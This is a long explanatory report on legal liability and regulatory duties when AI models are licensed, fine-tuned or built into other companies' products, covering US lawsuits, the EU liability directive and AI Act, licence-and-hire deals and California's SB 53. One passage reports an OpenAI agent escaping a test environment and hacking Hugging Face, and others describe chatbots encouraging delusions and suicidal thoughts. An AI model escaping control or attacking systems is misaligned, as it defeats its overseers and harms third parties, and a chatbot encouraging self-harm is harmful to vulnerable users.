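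Two of the three disputed features came from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024, and Lin has allowed the age claim to cover both. Mobley would find it harder to hold the developer of a general model liable if a vendor had rented the model. Chang distinguishes vendors that take a real part in the hiring decision from those that supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring. A rented model that ranks applicants on a vendor's instructions falls somewhere between the two. The theory depends on laws that mention agents, so it would not have helped Garcia.

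### Cases about developers' own products

The most prominent 2026 cases against model developers concern the developers' own products. In February, a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, including by encouraging delusions and suicidal thoughts. The National Law Review reports that OpenAI's filings in those cases describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". In a father's lawsuit over his son's suicide, Google made the related argument in May that a chatbot's changing replies are unsuitable for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

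These rulings will still affect developers whose models are in other companies' products. If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service, OpenAI can make the same argument about the model it supplies to a toymaker. The toymaker's customer would find it easier to begin a claim against OpenAI if the court decides that ChatGPT is a product.

A claimant would still have to show what was wrong with the product. A design-defect claim often relies on showing that the manufacturer could have used a safer design. The National Law Review predicts that this will be difficult for language models because no programmer chose the words that caused the harm. It quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses some words over others. When two companies are involved, the claimant must also show whether the fault lay in the model or in what the deployer built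 around it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment in July and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The case doesn't appear to raise the question of who is responsible for a licensed model.

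*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI misled the public about safety, and that he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The case could affect licensing indirectly, because Bonta's main theory is public nuisance, which concerns the danger a company creates for the public, regardless of whose brand is on the product.

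### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026. The old rules continue to cover earlier products, so the new ones don't apply to an app released in November 2026, even if someone is hurt in 2027. The directive originally said "after 9 December", which left products released on the 9th under neither set of rules. The EU corrected the date in May 2026, but the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still uses the original wording.

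Member states must put the directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026. Until a country does so, the directive normally can't impose duties on a private company, so someone injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older national law. The new national laws generally can't give victims more or less protection than the directive does.

The directive defines software as a product, which settles the main preliminary dispute in *Garcia*. According to DataGuidance, a legal research service, the recitals that explain the directive's articles say developers of AI systems should count as manufacturers. A component can be intangible, and the definition of a component includes digital services that a product needs to work. A model that an app reaches through an interface should therefore count as a component, just as a copy of the weights would.

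An injured person can claim from several companies:

- The manufacturer of the product, which includes any company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on it. This manufacturer is also liable for defects in the components it integrates.
- The manufacturer of a defective component that made the product defective.
- If either manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.
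- A distributor that can't identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same can apply to some online marketplaces.

The rules cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. They don't cover discrimination, so someone like Mobley would have to sue under other laws. They also exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model for free isn't liable under them, but a company that sells a product built on that model is liable for the model's defects.

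A component maker can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. For example, a developer can use this defence if an app's system prompt tells its safe model to discourage users from seeing doctors. The developer has to prove that its customer caused the defect, and raising doubts about where the fault lay is not enough.

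### Fine-tuning, evidence and contracts

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer. A change is substantial if product safety rules say it is. Where those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger. Fine-tuning a general model to give medical advice could meet both conditions.

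But a developer that allows fine-tuning may still be responsible for a change it never saw. The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A licence that permits fine-tuning looks like consent, although a court might require something more specific than a general permission.

The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its changes didn't affect. This may be possible for a company that put a new radio in a car, but it would be much harder with a model like Cursor's Composer 2, because the training changed all of Kimi's weights.

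A company's duties also continue for as long as it controls the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect appeared only after release. It loses that defence if the defect came from software or a missing safety update that was within its control. This exception should often apply to developers that run their own models.

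The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

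These rules partly solve a problem that Garcia would have faced at trial, which is that the companies had most of the evidence about the model. A claimant still has to make her claim plausible before she gets the documents, and she may need an expert to do that.

Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly liable, so the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. They can't limit what they owe her by contract, including through the app's own terms. A company that pays can seek a contribution from the others under national law. An app company can give up that right against a small software supplier, which protects a startup that sells a model to a much larger company.

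### Who pays if the seller is insolvent?

Suppose a small company sells a health assistant under its own brand, and a large developer supplies the model through an interface. The assistant tells a woman that two of her medicines are safe to take together. The combination permanently damages her kidneys, and her care and lost earnings come to 1 million dollars or euros. The small company has no insurance and becomes insolvent, leaving only 50,000 for her.

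In the US, the woman can sue the small company both as the seller of the product and for negligence. She may well win, but she will collect only 50,000. To recover the rest, she has to sue the developer. The developer will argue that its model is a service, that the model's answers are speech and that its terms made the small company responsible for checking those answers. If those arguments fail, then unless her claim is for negligence, she must still prove either that the model was defective or that the developer took a substantial part in building the assistant.

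Even if she wins against both companies, the amount she collects depends on the state. Suppose the jury finds the small company 60% responsible and the developer 40%. Under joint liability, the developer has to cover what the small company can't pay. In states that limit a defendant to its own share, the developer pays 400,000 and more than half of her loss goes uncompensated.

In the EU, the small company is liable as the manufacturer if national law has implemented the new directive and the assistant is new enough to be covered. The developer is also liable if a defect in its model made the assistant defective. In that case, the woman can collect the rest of the million from the developer without a dispute over each company's share of responsibility. The developer can ask the small company for a contribution, but the small company has no money left.

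| Outcome | Small company pays | Developer pays | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: only the small company is liable | 50,000 | Nothing | 950,000 |
| US: both are liable, each for its own share | 50,000 | 400,000 | 550,000 |
| US: both are jointly liable | 50,000 | 950,000 | Nothing |
| EU: a defective model made the assistant defective | 50,000 | 950,000 | Nothing |
| EU: the defect came only from the small company's design | 50,000 | Nothing | 950,000 |

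Under the EU rules, the cause of the bad answer therefore matters a great deal. If the model gives the same answer when used without the assistant, she has a good case against the developer. The developer might still argue that a general model isn't defective just because it makes medical mistakes, particularly if its documentation warned against medical use. A court would have to decide how safe people may expect a general model to be when its developer knows that companies build health products on it. The directive makes reasonably foreseeable use relevant, which helps her case.

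If the small company had instructed the model to be reassuring about side effects, the developer could probably prove that the fault lay in the assistant's design. She would then be left with 50,000, as in the worst US outcome.

If the developer is outside the EU, she can also claim from its authorised representative or the model's importer. That may not help, because the importer could be the insolvent company. The directive allows member states to compensate victims in this position through special schemes, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to.

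## What happens to safety duties when a company hires the team and licenses the technology?

A startup can stay in business but lose the ability to look after its product. After a licence-and-hire deal like Google's with Character.AI, the startup still has the product, the users and the liabilities, which courts will usually leave with it. Monitoring and retesting the model also remain the startup's job unless the two companies agree otherwise, even if the people who knew how to do it have left.

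### How the deal works

The buyer hires the startup's founders and best researchers, who leave at about the same time. It also pays to license the startup's technology, normally on a non-exclusive basis, so the startup can still use the technology and license it to others. The startup passes much of the money to its investors, replaces any leaders who have left, and continues with its remaining staff. The buyer doesn't need to acquire shares, though some buyers take a minority stake.

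*The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) calls these deals "practically an acquisition", and *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) calls them reverse acquihires. In an older kind of acquihire, the buyer bought the whole company to get its staff, and every shareholder got part of the price.

A buyer that wants only a startup's staff could hire them without licensing its technology. Hutchinson argues that the licence fee mainly serves to buy off investors, who might otherwise sue the founders and directors for letting the company's most valuable staff go. Google's deal with Character.AI fits this argument, since people who worked on AI at Google told the Wall Street Journal they didn't know what Google would do with the licensed technology. A buyer with no plans for a startup's model has little reason of its own to keep testing it.

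Hiring the team and licensing the technology is also faster than buying the company. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify US competition authorities of a large acquisition and then wait up to 30 days before completing it. Significant investigations take nearly a year on average, according to research that Hutchinson cites. Buyers don't treat a licence and a set of job offers as an acquisition, so they don't file a notice or wait.

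### Five deals

The table draws on Fridman and Hutchinson for the first four deals and on *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) for the fifth.

| Deal | Date | Reported payment | Who left | What became of the startup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $620 million for a licence, $30 million for a promise not to sue | Nearly all of about 70 employees | New leaders began selling its technology to businesses |
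| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Undisclosed | Founders and nearly two-thirds of employees | It continued under new management |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Founders and 30 employees | It kept running its app |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive and other key staff | Another startup, Cognition, took over what remained |
| Nvidia and Poolside | August 2026 | $6 billion for a licence, plus a $1 billion investment | 109 employees received job offers | It continues under its three founders |

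Inflection's chatbot, Pi, offered advice and friendship to more than a million users. Such conversations need careful monitoring, but Inflection lost nearly everyone who had built Pi. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman took charge of a new consumer AI division at Microsoft. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened investigations into Microsoft's deal and Amazon's. According to Fridman, the FTC had published no findings on Microsoft's deal by May 2026, and Hutchinson describes both investigations as apparently stalled.

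Under the Character.AI deal, the founders returned to Google, where Noam Shazeer now co-leads work on Gemini and Daniel De Freitas is a research scientist, as Nolan reports. The startup made one of its biggest safety changes without them. In October 2025 it announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats, and it introduced a new age-checking system. A company can evidently still make safety changes after such a deal. But Character.AI acted 14 months after the deal, while facing lawsuits and an FTC inquiry into chatbots and children, so the ban is little evidence of how well it had been monitoring its users until then.

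Google made its deal with Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, after OpenAI tried and failed to buy the company for $3 billion. According to Park and Shih (2025), in *Margin of Safety #22*, that purchase collapsed after Microsoft, which had rights to OpenAI's technology, declined to give up access to Windsurf's. They say about 40 key staff went to Google. According to an investor's account, Founder Collective's *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires*, Windsurf's recent employees got nothing until Cognition stepped in.

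Poolside's deal leaves more of the company's leadership in place. Nvidia licensed the software Poolside had used to build its models, and Poolside told its investors the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". Poolside still plans to pay them the $6 billion by the end of 2027.

These figures don't show who was left to handle safety. Fridman's headcounts don't separate safety staff from other employees, and Hutchinson doesn't discuss safety staff. Nearly everyone left Inflection, so few of the people who had worked on safety can have stayed. Much less can be inferred from the other companies' totals. The 30 employees who left Character.AI may have included all, some or none of the people who understood its filters.

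### The Groq inquiry

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured a deal with the chip designer Groq to avoid antitrust review. Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence from Groq and hired several of its executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the price at $17 billion, while Dina gives $20 billion. The department opened its inquiry soon after the companies announced the deal in December 2025, and has formally asked Nvidia for information.

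The Justice Department could seek fines over Nvidia's deal with Groq but probably won't try to unwind it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. The department would have to argue that the arrangement worked as a merger even though Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. Nvidia calls the deal an example of the American system promoting innovation, but Stanciuc points out that this doesn't answer the question about the deal's structure. The investigators have reached no conclusion and may find nothing wrong, according to 许 in *规避反垄断审查？*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. 许 also notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced a review of such deals in January.

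Fridman thinks the authorities have a better case than the companies assume. The notification law covers purchases of assets as well as shares, and Fridman would count a startup's know-how as an asset that moves with its staff. Under its rules, the FTC can also look past a deal structure chosen to avoid filing. Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million in 2019 to settle a case over such a structure. However, officials have traditionally counted tangible assets such as machinery, and courts have rarely had to interpret the rules because most cases settle.

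A duty to file would help safety only indirectly. Competition officials would ask how the deal affects rivals and prices, but probably not who will handle messages from suicidal users once the engineers have left. The waiting period would at least give the companies time to assign that work. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, argues that unexamined deals reduce safety by leaving less variety in the technology available. That may be true in the long run, but it is a separate problem from the loss of a chatbot's monitoring team.

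### Does the buyer inherit the liabilities?

Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* cites a panellist who described these deals as "coordinated hiring events" that let buyers avoid the startup's liabilities and unwanted assets. Avoiding the liabilities is part of the deals' appeal.

The law mostly supports the buyers. Successor liability rules determine when a company that takes over a business also takes over its liabilities. In the United States, a company that buys another's assets generally doesn't take on the seller's liabilities. The California Supreme Court listed the four usual exceptions in *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977): the buyer agreed to take on the liabilities, the deal amounted to a merger, the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or the parties made the deal to escape the seller's debts.

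An injured user would first have to show that the buyer had acquired the startup's assets before relying on any exception. The startup still owns its technology after granting a non-exclusive licence, and employees aren't property that it can sell. Fridman's argument about know-how might help the user, but it concerns antitrust law, and a court hearing an injury claim wouldn't have to adopt it.

**Agreement.** A buyer can promise to take on the startup's liabilities, but it has little reason to. Courts can also infer a promise from the circumstances, though they may demand clear evidence. In *Franklin v. USX Corp* (2001), a woman had developed cancer after her parents brought asbestos dust home from a wartime shipyard. The company that later bought the business had sent letters telling customers it would complete their orders and telling government bodies it would keep the same business policies.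 The trial judge treated the letters as evidence that the buyer had accepted the shipyard's liabilities. The California Court of Appeal disagreed, because the purchase contract plainly excluded those liabilities.

To decide whether a deal was in effect a merger, courts ask whether the buyer paid only in shares, continued the business and took on the liabilities needed to run it, and whether the seller closed and its shareholders became the buyer's. A typical licence-and-hire deal fails most of this test, because the buyer pays cash and the startup carries on. The cash alone may be decisive. In *Franklin*, the court overturned a verdict of more than $5 million because the buyer had paid an adequate price in cash, and it found no California case that had made such a buyer pay for personal injuries.

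To invoke the continuation exception, claimants can point to people who held senior positions at both companies, as Suleyman did at Inflection and Microsoft. In *Franklin*, though, the same man had been president of both the seller and the buyer, and that didn't outweigh the adequate price. A better argument is that the rule assumes the seller's creditors can claim against the cash, but Inflection immediately used its payment to pay off investors. Even this may not be enough. Alad's owners also ended up with the proceeds of their sale, and the court still refused to apply the exception because nobody disputed that the money had been available to creditors when the company closed.

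Companies reportedly make these deals for speed, for talent and to avoid antitrust review. Avoiding a competition regulator is different from cheating a startup's creditors. To show that a deal was meant to escape the startup's debts, a claimant would need something like an email showing that the companies emptied the startup because they expected lawsuits from its users.

### California's exception for product lines

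Herbert Ray fell from an allegedly defective ladder in a university laundry room in March 1969. Its maker, the Alad Corporation, had sold its factory, stock, name and goodwill the previous summer for more than $207,000 and then dissolved. The buyer set up a new Alad Corporation, which made the same ladders with the same workers and gave customers no sign that the owner had changed. None of the four exceptions applied, so the California Supreme Court created another for strict product liability.

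The court gave three reasons for holding the new company liable. The sale had left Ray with almost no chance of compensation from the original company. The new company could estimate the risk from old ladders and spread the cost among its customers. It was also fair for the new company to bear the burden that came with the reputation it was using.

The part of this reasoning about know-how fits a licence-and-hire deal best. The court noted that the new Alad could judge the risks because it had the design records, the factory workers and, for about six months, the former general manager as a consultant. Google likewise hired people who knew Character.AI's product. But it didn't take over the product or its name, so it had no Character.AI customers to spread the cost across and couldn't use the startup's reputation.

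The first reason also fits poorly, because Character.AI still exists and a user can sue it. If a startup failed two years after its deal, a claimant would have to show that the deal caused it to fail. Microsoft's deal is somewhat closer to *Ray*, since Fridman argues that Microsoft took over Inflection's original mission, but Inflection kept its name and technology.

The exception is narrow even for physical products such as ladders. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) counted only two California rulings in more than twenty years that had used it to hold a successor liable. In *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc* (1999), the California Court of Appeal refused to extend it to negligence. Courts elsewhere have rejected it altogether. *Product Line Liability Just Doesn't Fly* (2017), an article in a journal for defence lawyers, describes how Illinois courts and a federal appeals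 court did so in cases about aircraft. An injured chatbot user would also have to persuade the court that the chatbot was a product.

A buyer can still be liable for its own conduct. Megan Garcia's claims against Google, for example, concerned what Google itself had done for Character.AI before the deal. New York law may also require a successor to warn earlier customers about a danger, even if it hasn't inherited any liability. LexPlug's *Schumacher v. Richards Shear Co*, a summary of a 1983 case about a metal-cutting machine, lists the relevant factors as the successor's contacts with the customers, its knowledge of defects and its prospect of economic advantage. A company that hires a chatbot's engineers may well know about the chatbot's defects, but it usually has no dealings with the users, so it's also uncertain whether this duty would apply.

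### What changes in a full acquisition

When a buyer acquires all of a startup's shares, the startup keeps its debts and legal claims. In a merger, the surviving company takes them on.

Suppose a startup's companion app has injured several users. In a licence-and-hire deal, a buyer pays the startup $600 million. The startup distributes $590 million to its investors and keeps $10 million. A court later awards the injured users $40 million. They collect the $10 million and are still owed $30 million. They might recover some of that from the investors through another lawsuit, because the law sometimes lets creditors reclaim money that a company paid out when it couldn't cover its debts.

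If the buyer had acquired the whole company for $600 million, that money would also have gone to the shareholders. But the startup would still have its technology and its income, and the users could claim against both. The buyer isn't automatically liable for the debts of a company it owns, but it would have a good reason to pay the $40 million, because otherwise it could lose the business it had just bought.

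This prospect makes buyers look for problems in advance. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Risks to M&A Deals Require Early Planning and Model Testing* advises them to map a target's models and intended uses to the applicable level of risk before the purchase closes. A buyer that instead licenses the technology and hires the team faces less risk from the startup's past, so it has less reason to ask whether the chatbot has hurt anyone.

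A full acquisition doesn't guarantee that anyone will look after the product, because the new owner can dismiss the safety team or move it to other work. But the owner controls both the staff and the product, so it can move an engineer back to the product if something goes wrong.

### Is a surviving startup better for its users?

Supporters of these deals can point out that the product survives. In older acquihires, the buyer often shut the product down, according to Founder Collective. A shutdown can hurt people who depend on a chatbot. When Character.AI restricted its younger users, lawyers for families suing the company worried about the effect of suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on it.

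The staff also have a strong claim to be free to leave, even if the startup's chatbot still needs monitoring. A rule that made it difficult to hire whole teams would burden employees as well as large companies. Fridman, who wants more scrutiny of these deals, accepts that hiring for talent can raise salaries and give skilled people the resources to make better products.

The main criticism is that the remaining company may be a startup in name only. One venture capitalist quoted by Fridman described the remaining employees as "left back on the ghost ship". Fridman worries mostly about competition and the employees' lost shares. The danger for safety is that the app looks the same after the people who understood it have left, so a girl who confides in a companion app can't tell that the team behind it resigned last month.

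Survival is therefore better than closure only if someone competent is running the product. The deals don't prevent this, but the companies have to plan for it.

### What a handover agreement would need to cover

The buyer and the startup could deal with most of these problems in the licence contract. The table lists what the startup is likely to lose and terms that would protect it.

| What could be lost | How it happens | What the agreement should require |
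|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Details are in departing employees' messages, or nobody left understands the files | Staff write up every serious incident before they leave, and the startup keeps the complete file |
| Monitoring | The people who reviewed warnings now work for the buyer | A named person at the startup takes over on the first day, and the buyer provides cover until that person is ready |
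| Knowledge of faults | Engineers know about weaknesses they never wrote down | Engineers list known and suspected faults and answer the startup's questions for a year; each company tells the other about new faults in the shared technology |
| Retesting | The startup can change the model but can no longer test it properly | The startup gets the tests, tools and past results, and makes no major change until it has staff who can use them |
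| Promises to users and regulators | New leaders don't know about them, or change the business | The companies list every promise and who will keep it, and the startup gives regulators a new contact |
| Money for claims | The startup pays the licence fee out to investors | The startup sets aside money or buys insurance before it pays them |

The duty to share information about new faults should last as long as both companies use the technology, because fixing the buyer's product does not protect the startup's users.

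Incident records can contain private conversations. Katten's *AI Deals Call for Tailored Approach to Address Hidden Risks* warns that customers' consent, limits on what data may be used for and European privacy law can all restrict what a buyer does with a target's data. The simplest approach is for the startup, which still runs the product, to keep the records and give the buyer a summary without names.

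Departing engineers may have promised confidentiality to both employers, so the agreement should expressly allow them to discuss safety. They could help the startup as paid consultants, much as Alad's former manager helped the company that took over his business. The buyer may worry that a court would treat this help as a promise to take on the startup's liabilities. A clause stating who is liable for past and future harm would reduce that risk, but it wouldn't bind an injured user.

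It is less clear who would insist on any of this. Legislators have barely addressed such deals. New York has a clause on transferred models, but a startup that grants a non-exclusive licence keeps its own rights. Hutchinson suggests that investors should demand a veto over future deals, along with other terms to protect their returns. They could also use the veto to require a proper handover, though holding back money for injured users would reduce their own payout.

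The startup's directors therefore need to settle the terms before anyone resigns, while the buyer still needs their agreement to the licence. Once the buyer has the licence and the staff, it has much less reason to lend an engineer back to the startup.

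## Which company do AI laws treat as responsible?

The main AI statutes use two different tests. The EU AI Act mainly holds responsible the company that puts a model or product on the market under its own name, while the California and New York laws hold responsible the company that trained the model. An app company that builds on someone else's model can therefore have duties in Europe, but it has none under the two state laws if it only licenses or hosts the model. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely changes which company is responsible under either test, even though it can weaken a model's safeguards.

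A startup that licenses its technology and loses its engineers to a larger company generally keeps any duties it had under AI laws. These laws specify what companies must document, test and report, while product liability and negligence law determine who pays an injured person.

### Models and systems have separate providers

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, such as Google's Gemini, from an AI system, a product built with a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, isn't general-purpose, however much training it had.

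A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. It doesn't matter whether the company charges for the model or where the company is based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business. The European Commission's examples include access through an interface, a cloud service, a public download and a copy on the customer's own machines. A developer that licenses a new model's weights to a bank in Frankfurt has therefore placed the model on the market, just as if it had sold access through an interface.

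The Act defines a system's provider in much the same way. In the Snapchat case, Google is the provider of Gemini and Snap is the provider of My AI. The Act uses "deployer" for a company that uses a system in its own work, such as a bank that buys a finished chatbot for its staff.

The company whose name is on a model can be its provider even if another company did the technical work. For example, if Google trained a model on Apple's behalf and Apple placed it on the EU market as its own, Apple would be the provider. Hosting alone doesn't make a company a provider. If a developer uploads its model to another company's online repository, the developer is still the provider.

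Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause large-scale damage across the EU. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

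### When another company becomes the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act lets responsibility for a system pass from one company to another. It applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

If a recruitment agency buys a screening system that is already on the market and sells it under its own brand, the agency becomes the provider, although its contract with the original company can allocate the duties differently. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. The same happens if a company changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk, as the agency would if it used a general chatbot to rank applicants.

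The original company then stops being the provider of that system. It must still supply the information and technical access that the new provider can reasonably expect, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer whose usage policy bans using its system for hiring decisions may therefore owe no help to a customer that ignores the ban. That is fair to the developer, but job applicants would be better off if the customer had the information.

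Article 25 also requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts. These must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. If a medical chatbot counts as high-risk, its maker therefore has a legal reason to ask the model developer for more than its standard terms. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models.

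These rules do little to protect the girl who confides in a companion app, because companion chatbots generally aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The app company is still the system's provider, but its duties are light. The main one is to make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

Most of the Act's high-risk rules, including Article 25, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposal did not postpone the duties of model providers.

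### What developers must tell the companies that build on their models

A model's provider must prepare documents for companies that want to build the model into their own systems. According to the European Commission, these must cover the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of the data used to train and test it. The provider must keep the documents up to date and make them available without waiting for a request.

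The list doesn't mention the results of safety tests. Those go into separate technical documentation, which the developer shows to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, when asked. An app company could argue that it is entitled to some of the results anyway, because the Act requires the documents it receives to help it understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and limitations are hard to explain without saying how often the model fails. Even without the results, the Act entitles the app company to more information than the developers' standard contracts do.

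Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide either set of documents, unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, and the developer doesn't make money from it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify, because its licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement.

### A developer that excludes Europe

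The AI Act can apply to a developer that sells only outside the EU, because its customers can bring the model in. Suppose a developer in Singapore licenses a new model to a Canadian company, which builds it into a tutoring app and sells the app in Germany. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the app is, and treats the Singapore developer as the model's provider.

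The developer can avoid this if it has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU, including inside other companies' systems. The Canadian company then becomes the provider of the model as well as the app.

This rule ensures that some company is always responsible for the model, but the Canadian company may be unable to meet its duties. It would have to document how the Singapore developer trained the model and summarise the training data, which it may never have seen. If the model posed systemic risk, the company would also have to evaluate and reduce dangers that the developer understands far better. Selling in Germany would also break the licence, so the developer might refuse to help. A company in this position should get the information before it signs the licence, or build its European version on another model.

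### The one-third line

Many licensees fine-tune the models they license. The AI Act doesn't say when this makes them providers of the altered model, so the European Commission proposed that a company should count as the provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

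For a model trained with 5×10^25 operations, the threshold is about 1.7×10^25. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the model has 400 billion weights and uses all of them for every token, its original training covered about 21 trillion tokens. A licensee would have to train it on about 7 trillion more to cross the threshold.

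An insurance company might fine-tune the model on 100 million tokens of its own documents, roughly as much text as 750 novels. That takes about 2.4×10^20 operations, 70,000 times fewer than the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently cross the threshold and expects the number to grow as companies spend more on modifying models. Cursor is more likely than the insurer to cross it, because it retrained Kimi so extensively. Whether it did so with Composer 2 depends on how much computing it used compared with Moonshot.

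The threshold is lower when the licensee doesn't know how much computing power the developer used and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, it falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24. A licensee that used 5×10^24 operations to modify the model in the example would then be a provider, although it wouldn't be one if it knew the true figure. Licensees therefore have good reason to ask for the figure, since they can take on extra duties if the developer keeps it secret.

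It may also be unclear who modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface, the customer supplies the data, but the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission's guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be important in deciding which of them modified the model.

A licensee whose changes exceed the threshold generally has to document only those changes and the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The licensee must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models.

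The Commission set this line because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. Computing power is a reasonable proxy for new abilities, since a model usually needs a lot of training to gain them, but it is a poor proxy for lost safeguards. In Fraser and colleagues' study, small models became less safe after fine-tuning on everyday questions and answers, and a licensee doing the same kind of training would stay far below the line.

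The guidelines treat the one-third compute threshold as only an indication of whether a change was significant, so the Commission could argue that a licensee which removed a powerful model's refusals with little compute had still significantly changed the model's systemic risk. But the licensee would point to the Commission's own answers to common questions, which describe the threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation.

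They also apply only to the AI Act. Under the Product Liability Directive, a much smaller modification could make a licensee liable as a manufacturer.

### California asks who did the training

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places its duties on a frontier developer, which it defines as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The full definition of a developer, reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack, adds that the person must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power.

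SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Kumma's conversations about sex and matches would fall far outside this definition. The law also expressly excludes risk from the federal government's lawful activity, even if the Pentagon used a frontier model to choose targets.

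Before deploying a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Larger developers must also publish a frontier safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. To deploy means "to make a frontier model available to a third party", whether to use, alter, copy or build into other software, so licensing the weights to another company counts as deployment. A developer whose first customer for a new model is a bank that will run it privately must still publish the report. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model is exempt, so a developer can send it to an outside testing laboratory without publishing anything first.

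A licensee that offers the same model to its own customers also makes it available to third parties, but only frontier developers have a duty to publish. A company that only licenses or hosts a model hasn't trained it, so it has no duties under SB 53. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm DWT interprets New York's almost identical definitions the same way, and applies this interpretation to companies that use, deploy or build applications on other companies' models.

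Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. California gives them 15 days and New York will give them 72 hours, as DWT point out. But if the model runs on a licensee's machines, the developer may never hear of the incident, because neither the two laws nor the developers' standard contracts require the licensee to tell it. New York will let any member of the public report an incident, so the licensee could do so voluntarily, but it might not want to draw attention to its own failure.

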